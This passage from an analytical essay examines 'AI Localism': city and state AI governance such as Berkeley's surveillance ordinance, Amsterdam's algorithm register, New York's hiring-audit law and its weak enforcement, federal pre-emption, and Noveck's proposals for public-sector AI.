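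The report offers almost no evidence for the "more impactful" claim. Such evidence could include the number of purchases that Berkeley's departments dropped because they couldn't justify them, or a comparison of police surveillance in Berkeley and in similar cities without an ordinance. One of the few figures in the report is attendance at a Robot Block Party in Boston, where more than 4,500 people saw 12 robots, but nobody checked what the visitors learned about AI.

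The report includes New York's task force on automated decisions among its examples of accountability and credits it with the idea for the algorithms officer. But in *Dutch Comfort*, Cath and Jansen (2021) cite the task force as a failure, pointing to a 2019 article in The Verge in which one of its members called it "a waste".

A 2018 Seattle ordinance requires city departments to submit new surveillance technology for review and a council vote. A local blogger later requested police records on Clearview AI, a facial recognition service that the council had not approved. PubliCola reported that she received about 200 emails, some of which suggested that an officer had been in touch with the company and had possibly used the service. The ordinance gave her a rule to hold the police to, but the emails became public only because she requested them. A database entry for the ordinance would not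 show whether officers obeyed it.

By 2022 the GovLab had collected more than 100 case studies of AI Localism. Like its collection of data collaboratives, this one provides no success rate. In October 2022, the GovLab's *How to stop our cities from being turned into AI jungles* presented the same ten principles and conceded that "we still lack a systematic method to assess their effectiveness", or even the need for such initiatives. The report published two months later omits that sentence but still claims that cities are more effective.

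### Sidewalk Labs in Toronto

The GovLab changed its mind about one prominent case. Starting in 2017, Sidewalk Labs, a sister company of Google, worked with the public agency Waterfront Toronto to plan Quayside, a 12-acre district with sensors throughout. In February 2020, Verhulst and Sloane praised the local response. They wrote that a coalition of academics, civic groups and others had formed to hold Sidewalk Labs to account, and that the company had agreed to follow six guidelines for "responsible artificial intelligence".

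Members of Waterfront Toronto's Digital Strategy Advisory Panel had already complained in *DSAP Preliminary Commentary and Questions* (2019) that the company's master plan was inaccessible and short of detail on many of its digital elements. The company scaled the project back that October, according to Planetizen, and won approval for several large parts of it the month the essay appeared. Three months later it abandoned the project, so the six guidelines were never really tested.

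In 2022, Marcucci and colleagues used the project as a warning that AI Localism is not necessarily good governance and that local projects can "encroach" on public freedoms. They attributed the cancellation to a lack of transparency and public trust, together with the uncertainty of the pandemic. The company's chief executive, Daniel Doctoroff, gave only the economic reason. Dezeen's *Sidewalk Labs abandons Toronto smart city during pandemic* quotes him as saying that it had become too difficult to make the project "financially viable" without giving up core parts of the plan. His statement doesn't settle the question, because a company has a motive to blame the economy rather than its critics, but the 2022 report offers no evidence that distrust was decisive.

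Both accounts can be right, because the essay praised the people who resisted the project and the report criticised the project itself. Revising the case after the cancellation was sensible, but the report doesn't mention that Verhulst had earlier presented it as a success. Readers would learn more if they knew what had changed his view.

Toronto also fits the essay's warning about capture better than its praise of local accountability. The agency that was supposed to protect the public was the company's partner in the deal. The Conversation's *Sidewalk Labs' smart-city plans for Toronto are dead. What's next?* calls the project "an obvious mess" and notes that the agency had no previous experience with data or intellectual property. The agency also wasn't purely local. A participant in The Site Magazine's *A Discussion on Tech in Toronto* pointed out that it answered to the city, the province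 and the federal government.

### The algorithm registers and "Dutch Comfort"

Amsterdam and Helsinki launched public registers of their algorithms in September 2020. According to Marcucci and colleagues, an entry describes the data behind an algorithm, how officials use its results and what biases or risks it may have. Residents can contact the people responsible and send feedback. The report recommends the registers as an example of "time-tested" transparency, though they were then only about two years old.

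Corinne Cath and Fieke Jansen, who had both done fieldwork on digital government in the Netherlands, had published a much less favourable view of the registers in 2021. They were answering the philosopher Luciano Floridi, who had welcomed the registers as a way to make AI a normal public utility and thought officials would behave better simply because someone might be watching.

Cath and Jansen found eight entries in the registers. Helsinki's five were mostly chatbots for city services. Amsterdam's three were for checking parking, sorting complaints about public spaces and detecting illegal holiday rentals. Registration was voluntary, and the registers left out companies, the police and welfare, where algorithms have done some of the worst damage. In 2021 the Dutch government fell over a scandal in which the tax office, relying on automated systems, had wrongly accused thousands of families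 of fraud. That year Amsterdam removed two entries from its register's homepage, including one for a system that monitored social distancing during the pandemic.

Their deeper objection is that a register full of harmless examples can make AI in government seem normal. A city lists a system only after deciding to use it, so residents learn how it works without having been asked whether the city needs it. Cath and Jansen call the result "ethics theater", by analogy with security measures that make people feel safe without protecting them.

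Cath and Jansen are right about the gaps, and a register that omits the police and welfare can't be a city's main safeguard. Their claim about normalisation is harder to judge, because they offer no evidence that the registers changed what residents think. An entry can also help residents object to a system, since they can't object to one they have never heard of. The rental algorithm is not so harmless, because it estimates which residents are likely to be breaking the law. Cath and Jansen themselves call the registers a "laudable first step".

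The 2022 report contains a better response to their objection than the registers, though it doesn't address the objection itself. Berkeley's ordinance requires a department to justify a surveillance technology before buying it, when the city can still decide that it doesn't need one.

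## Arguments for local AI oversight and the record of local rules, 2023 to 2026

In November 2023 the British government held an AI Safety Summit for political and business leaders. It wanted the United States, the European Union and China to coordinate on safety. Others were calling for an AI version of the UN's climate science panel or of the International Atomic Energy Agency. The week of the summit, Verhulst (2023), in *AI Globalism and AI Localism*, used the term "AI globalism" for such efforts to govern AI through worldwide principles and bodies.

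Verhulst agreed that a technology that crosses borders needs international rules, but he wanted cities and states to keep testing their own so that global rules could draw on what they learned. This was a more modest claim than the one in the 2020 essay, that local governments were filling a gap left by negligent national ones. The gap was smaller by late 2023 because President Biden had signed an executive order on AI safety. Verhulst's view that local and global rules are complementary doesn't settle who decides when a city wants to ban something that a higher authority allows.

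### The case against a global citizens' assembly

Before the Paris AI summit of February 2025, several groups proposed a Global Citizens' Assembly on AI. A citizens' assembly is a randomly selected, broadly representative group of people who get time to learn about an issue, weigh the trade-offs and agree on proposals. In *The Case for Local and Regional Public Engagement in Governing Artificial Intelligence*, Verhulst and Chwalisz (2025) argued against putting much money into a global assembly. Claudia Chwalisz did not object to assemblies in general, since she runs DemocracyNext, a foundation that promotes them.

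Verhulst and Chwalisz's main reason is that no global public authority "with teeth" exists to carry out an assembly's recommendations. They also expect the recommendations to be vague. A global assembly on climate issued a declaration of seven one-sentence statements, one of which says that all governments must affirm and enforce the Paris Agreement. They found it hard to name any concrete effect of that assembly, apart from a worthwhile experience for participants.

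The point about power is stronger than the one about vagueness. One climate assembly can't show that all global assemblies will be vague, and this one may have been vague because its subject was so broad.

Verhulst and Chwalisz argue that local engagement has four benefits. Local people bring knowledge of how AI affects their own schools, hospitals and streets. They are also more likely to trust decisions they can see and influence. Engagement can earn a social licence for a use of AI. Finally, Verhulst and Chwalisz expect legitimate and informed decisions from assemblies where residents work with experts and officials over several rounds.

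They say that examining cases of AI Localism can identify these benefits, but they cite no case in which anyone measured trust or acceptance before and after. To illustrate local knowledge, they say that people in different countries may have different values about AI in health care, which supports national rules at least as much as city ones.

The paper ends with four proposals:

- local and regional assemblies on questions such as how students and teachers may use generative AI
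- citizens' assemblies on the EU's AI policy, held either country by country or across the whole Union
- training in AI, ethics and governance for local people
- local models of data governance that remain compatible with global standards, such as an experiment by the Serpentine gallery in London with collective control of a choral dataset

The EU has about 450 million people, so an assembly for the whole Union is hardly local, but the EU can pass binding law. The second proposal therefore suggests that Verhulst and Chwalisz care more about a connection to power than about being local.

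A local assembly has that connection only if the council agrees to it. The council can pass binding rules, which no global body can do for AI, but the assembly only advises. Gordon (2026), who has spent nearly two decades designing ways for American local governments to consult residents, writes in *Governments Can Use AI to Repair Public Trust* that, in his experience, officials reliably collect people's views and then do nothing with them. He sees "political power in holding a meeting" but very little in analysing the results. He is one practitioner and gives no count, but his account matters to the paper's argument because an ignored local assembly has no more effect than a global one. A council could reduce this risk by promising in advance to vote on each recommendation by a set date.

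### What the Repository counts

Verhulst and Chwalisz wrote that there was no shortage of local examples and pointed to the 153 in the AI Localism Repository, a public collection that the GovLab had relaunched in September 2024. The repository had just over 100 case studies in 2022. The GovLab's *Introducing the Updated AI Localism Repository* (2024) sorts entries by four mechanisms: principles, policies, processes for carrying out a policy, and procurement. Each entry also has one or more of ten areas of focus: accountability, AI ethics, consent, explainability, participation, privacy, procurement, responsibility, standardisation and transparency.

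The categories overlap. Procurement is both a mechanism and a focus, and "AI ethics" and "responsibility" are both defined as, in essence, using AI with good values in mind. The categories are good enough for finding examples, but a researcher could not use them to compare ethical measures with responsible ones, for example.

An entry that the GovLab added in 2025 describes how Reykjavik sorts AI tools for city staff into four tiers. Employees may use open tools with open data, while protected tools need the city's approval and extra data checks. Highly protected tools require strict supervision, and tools in the fourth tier are prohibited. The city's scheme follows a national data security framework.

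The London borough of Camden has done something close to what Verhulst and Chwalisz recommend. Its council asked a representative panel of residents to respond to examples of how it might use data and AI, then used their answers to write a Data Charter. The GovLab reports that the council has committed to revising the charter with further panels.

The third entry in the GovLab's post, which is subtitled "Five City-Level Approaches", is a state law. It bans AI from providing therapy or making treatment decisions in Illinois, and so forbids companies to sell such a service in a state of more than 12 million people. The Reykjavik and Camden entries are narrower. Reykjavik's tiers set which software city employees may use, and Camden's charter guides one council.

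The collection also includes Detroit's decision to add a sentence to about 300 requests for bids a year, encouraging contractors to use AI responsibly. The sentence doesn't affect how the city scores bids. Counting it the same as the Illinois ban makes the total a poor measure of how much AI local governments control.

The GovLab concluded from the Reykjavik entry that "risk-tiered guidance beats blanket rules", and from the Illinois entry that governments should set clear limits where the harms are acute. Both may be sound advice, but the post gives no results from either place and no comparison with a city that used blanket rules.

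### New York's hiring law

New York City's Local Law 144 provides much better evidence, because outsiders have checked whether employers obey it. Since July 2023, employers that use automated tools to decide whom to hire or promote have had to commission an independent bias audit every year, publish a summary and tell candidates about the tool.

The auditor compares how the tool treats people of different sexes and races. If 100 men and 100 women apply and the tool advances 50 of the men and 40 of the women, the selection rates are 0.5 and 0.4, and the impact ratio is 0.4 divided by 0.5, or 0.8. US regulators have long used a rule of thumb, the four-fifths rule, that treats a ratio below 0.8 as evidence of adverse impact. The city's Local Law 144 sets no minimum, so an employer that publishes a ratio of 0.5 can keep using the tool without violating it.

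For *Null Compliance* (2024), Wright and colleagues had 155 student investigators check 391 employers. They found audit reports from only 18 of them and notices to candidates from 13. These numbers don't prove that the other employers broke the law, because it covers only tools that "substantially assist or replace" human judgment, and employers decide for themselves whether theirs do. An employer with no audit on its website may be breaking the law, may consider itself exempt, or may not use such a tool. Wright and colleagues call this uncertainty "null compliance".

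Gerchick, Encarnación and colleagues (*Auditing the Audits*, 2025) tried to collect every audit published between July 2023 and early November 2024. The search took six researchers hundreds of hours because the city keeps no central list and some employers replaced old audits with new ones at the same web address. They found 44 reports covering 116 audits. They found audits for about 2% of the Fortune 500, roughly ten companies, although nearly all Fortune 500 companies use software to track applicants. Not all such software falls under the law, so the compliance rate is unknown.

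The audits themselves were often weak. Many applicants don't state their sex or race, and Gerchick and colleagues found that including these people could often push a tool below the four-fifths line. Suppose a tool advances 50 of 100 men and 45 of 100 women, so the ratio of the women's rate to the men's is 0.9. If another 50 applicants left the question blank, and all were women whom the tool rejected, the real rate for women is 45 out of 150, and the ratio falls to 0.6. This is the extreme case, but a reader of the published audit can't rule it out.

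The city's enforcement was also poor. DLA Piper's *Critical audit of NYC's AI hiring law signals increased risk for employers* (2026) summarises the New York State Comptroller's December 2025 audit of the first two years of enforcement. The city's consumer and worker protection department had reviewed 32 published bias audits and identified one problem. The state auditors found at least 17 potential problems in the same 32. When they made test calls to the city's 311 hotline to complain about hiring tools, 75% of the calls never reached the department. The Comptroller called enforcement "ineffective", and the department agreed to most of the recommendations.

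This counts against the claim that proximity makes local government responsive. The department relied on public complaints and is near the people who might make them. But rejected applicants seldom know that software made the decision, and those who did know had a good chance of reaching the wrong office.

The law's narrow scope also fits the warning about regulatory capture in Verhulst and Sloane's 2020 essay. Groves and colleagues, cited by Gerchick and colleagues, found that industry lobbying shaped the definition of a covered tool and helped keep disability, age and pregnancy out of the audits. The law led to 116 public audits, but nobody has shown that it made hiring fairer.

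### How cities and states govern their own use of AI

A city has more control over its own departments than over private employers, so its rules for them should be easier to enforce, but New York has had trouble here too. Verhulst and Sloane had presented the city's post of Algorithms Management and Policy Officer as a model. In January 2022 Mayor Eric Adams moved the officer's staff into a new Office of Technology and Innovation. A year later a state audit concluded that the city lacked "an effective AI governance framework" (City & State, 2023).

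The state comptroller, Tom DiNapoli, then checked what had changed by April 2026. According to City & State's *State audit finds room for improvement in NYC’s AI governance* (2026), the city had defined AI, issued preliminary guidance on generative AI and begun assessing risks. It still lacked a complete inventory of its AI tools and a formal way for the public to raise concerns. Agencies reported their own tools, and some risk assessments were voluntary. Laws the city council passed in 2025 require a new Office of Algorithmic Accountability to evaluate the tools and handle complaints. The office was due by June 2026. In July, City Hall said the budget included six positions for it, but by late August the city had announced nothing more.

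The GovLab gave a more favorable account of New York, reporting in August 2025 that the city had started or completed 31 of the 37 actions in its AI plan within a year. Both accounts can be accurate, since a city can start many actions without finishing an inventory. The state auditors asked the more useful question of whether the safeguards covered the tools agencies were using.

San Francisco's 2019 ban on facial recognition had a simpler loophole, since it didn't bind police forces outside the city. In May 2024 the Washington Post reported that the city's police had asked outside agencies to run facial recognition searches for them at least five times since the ban. A police spokesman said the requests violated the city's ordinance, but the department faced no consequences from the city. The ban has probably still reduced the use of the technology, because five known requests in five years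 is not many.

States, which the GovLab also counts as local, have failed too. California's legislature ordered an inventory of the high-risk automated systems that state agencies use. The technology department polled agency officials in two rounds of emails and reported that there were none. Siegel Singh (2026), in *“Going Back to Cali” for AI Governance Lessons*, easily found candidates, including an algorithm that scores how likely an unemployment claim is to be fraudulent. She thinks states can be the most agile regulators because they can change laws quickly, but that they lack the technical staff to carry out the laws they pass. A small city is likely to have a harder time than California, which is home to much of the AI industry.

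Local governments' written AI policies tend to be similar. The Benton Institute's *AI in Local Government* summarises an analysis of public documents from 21 cities and counties. The policies commonly include provisions on transparency, human oversight, bias, privacy and security, along with reminders to staff that existing law still applies. They also draw on federal, state and other local guidance. This borrowing makes the 2020 warning about fragmentation look overstated for governments' internal rules, and it weakens the claim that local rules are valuable because they fit local conditions. The analysis covers the contents of the documents, and practice can lag far behind them, as it has in New York.

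Even well-run local oversight would miss some of the most serious uses of AI. Dedyaev (2026), in *Algorithmic Governance in the United States*, compared thirty cases and found that cities mostly use AI to improve everyday services, while federal agencies use it more for surveillance and enforcement. He didn't choose the cases to be representative, so they don't show how common each use is. But if the pattern is broadly right, city councils have the most authority over the uses of AI that are least likely to do serious harm.

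### Pre-emption and the case for national rules

Federal pre-emption is now the biggest threat to these local rules in the United States. In 2025 the House of Representatives passed a budget bill that would have stopped states and cities from enforcing most AI laws for ten years. The Senate voted 99 to 1 that July to remove the moratorium. In December 2025 President Trump signed an executive order, *Ensuring a National Policy Framework for Artificial Intelligence*, which directed the Justice Department to set up a task force to challenge state AI laws in court. It also called for a draft bill to pre-empt them.

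An executive order alone can't cancel a state law. That takes an act of Congress, a federal rule that Congress has authorised, or a court ruling that the state law conflicts with federal law or the Constitution. City laws are more vulnerable than state laws because cities get their powers from the state, so the state legislature can override them too.

The order asked that the bill leave some state laws alone, including those on child safety, data centres, and state governments' own purchase and use of AI. Under such a bill, rules for public agencies would be safer than rules for private companies, so Local Law 144 would be at much greater risk than a Berkeley-style ordinance on what city departments may buy.

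The case for uniform national rules is good, and it is strongest for the AI models themselves. A developer releases the same model everywhere, so a local council has no special knowledge of it. If fifty states set different requirements for training and testing, a small company may not be able to pay for the lawyers a large one would use to keep up. Developers may also follow the rules of the strictest large state everywhere, so that California's lawmakers in effect make rules for people in Ohio, who can't vote them out. A local rule also does little against a danger such as a cyberattack, which can come from anywhere.

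The argument also applies to hiring software. A vendor sells the same tool across the country, so a national audit could draw on far more applicants than a New York audit can. A federal agency might also have had enough staff to notice 17 problems instead of one.

But this is a case for national rules, and a moratorium would remove state and local rules without replacing them. In February 2026 Siegel Singh described the country as still having no federal framework. A federal law could also set a minimum and let states and cities go further, as most federal privacy laws do, though this would give developers less certainty than a single standard. A sensible division would be to have national rules for how companies build and test powerful models, and let local governments decide whether a school or police department should use them.

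Local governments have much more control over the buildings that AI runs in, because a data centre needs land, water and power. On 3 November 2026 Americans voted on 41 local measures about data centres in ten states, by CNBC's count, and sided against the industry in nearly all of them, according to Political Wire's *Voters Rebuff Data Centers in Nearly Every Ballot Measure*. A September post on the GovLab's blog had counted at least 46 projects, worth more than $170 billion, that had been blocked, withdrawn or stalled since 2024. It blamed developers who often consulted residents only after making the main decisions. The votes give residents the "teeth" that Verhulst and Chwalisz looked for, but they govern land and electricity, and turning away a data centre gives a town no more say over what the models do.

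### Noveck's position

Noveck's book *Reboot: AI and the Race to Save Democracy* (Yale University Press, 2026) is about how public institutions can use AI to serve people better and involve them more. In October 2026, she argued in a New York Times essay for supporting every public servant with AI. According to the GovLab's summary, she called for investment in training the public workforce, giving staff secure access to several AI models, and using government purchasing power to build open and accountable AI.

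She had explained the third in March, in a post on Reboot Democracy, her project's website. Governments buy a lot of AI, so they can insist on terms such as the right to move their data and systems to another supplier. These terms could apply even to companies that a city has no power to regulate, if those companies want the contract.

Noveck leads InnovateUS, a programme linked to the GovLab that has trained more than 250,000 public employees through free courses in AI and other skills. In April 2026 New York State extended its AI training to more than 100,000 state employees after a pilot with 1,200. In surveys, people on the introductory courses were unsure at first whether AI was relevant to their jobs and what the rules allowed. Afterwards they reported more knowledge and confidence. InnovateUS acknowledges that it doesn't yet know whether the training improves public services. Confidence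 is an especially weak measure of that, since officials who feel confident can misuse AI just as easily.

Noveck also wants governments to listen better. In *Democracy has a listening problem. These AI tools could actually help*, an excerpt from the book, she writes that institutions have designed consultations "more as exercises in public relations" than as attempts to share power. Gordon makes much the same complaint. Noveck says AI can help officials make sense of thousands of comments that they would otherwise leave unread. After the 2025 Los Angeles wildfires, for example, California used AI to turn more than 1,300 comments into 19 policy options. Residents discussed and ranked the options, and their priorities went into a recovery plan. AI removes the amount of reading as an excuse for ignoring people, but it doesn't help when officials don't want to hear their views.

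Noveck and José Luis Martí, a legal philosopher, criticised an experiment in which AI agents deliberate and vote on people's behalf, arguing that predicting what someone prefers is not the same as representing them. A reviewer for Inside Story, an Australian magazine, called her book *Reboot* "a serious book about a real problem" but, in important ways, "the wrong book for this moment".

Noveck and Verhulst both want residents to take part before officials decide, see procurement as a way to influence companies, and think public servants need to understand AI. Noveck and the Repository have both used Camden as an example. But Verhulst focuses on which level of government should set the rules, and he favours cities and states. Noveck cares more about whether a government is able to act, and the examples in her essay range from New Jersey to South Korea.

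New York's hiring law shows why her emphasis is needed. The city had the authority to enforce the law, but its reviewers skipped their own procedures and didn't consult the city's technology office. Better training might well have helped them find more than one problem in 32 audits, but only the council can close the gap that lets employers decide whether the law applies to them. None of the three investments in her essay would establish when an agency shouldn't use AI at all.
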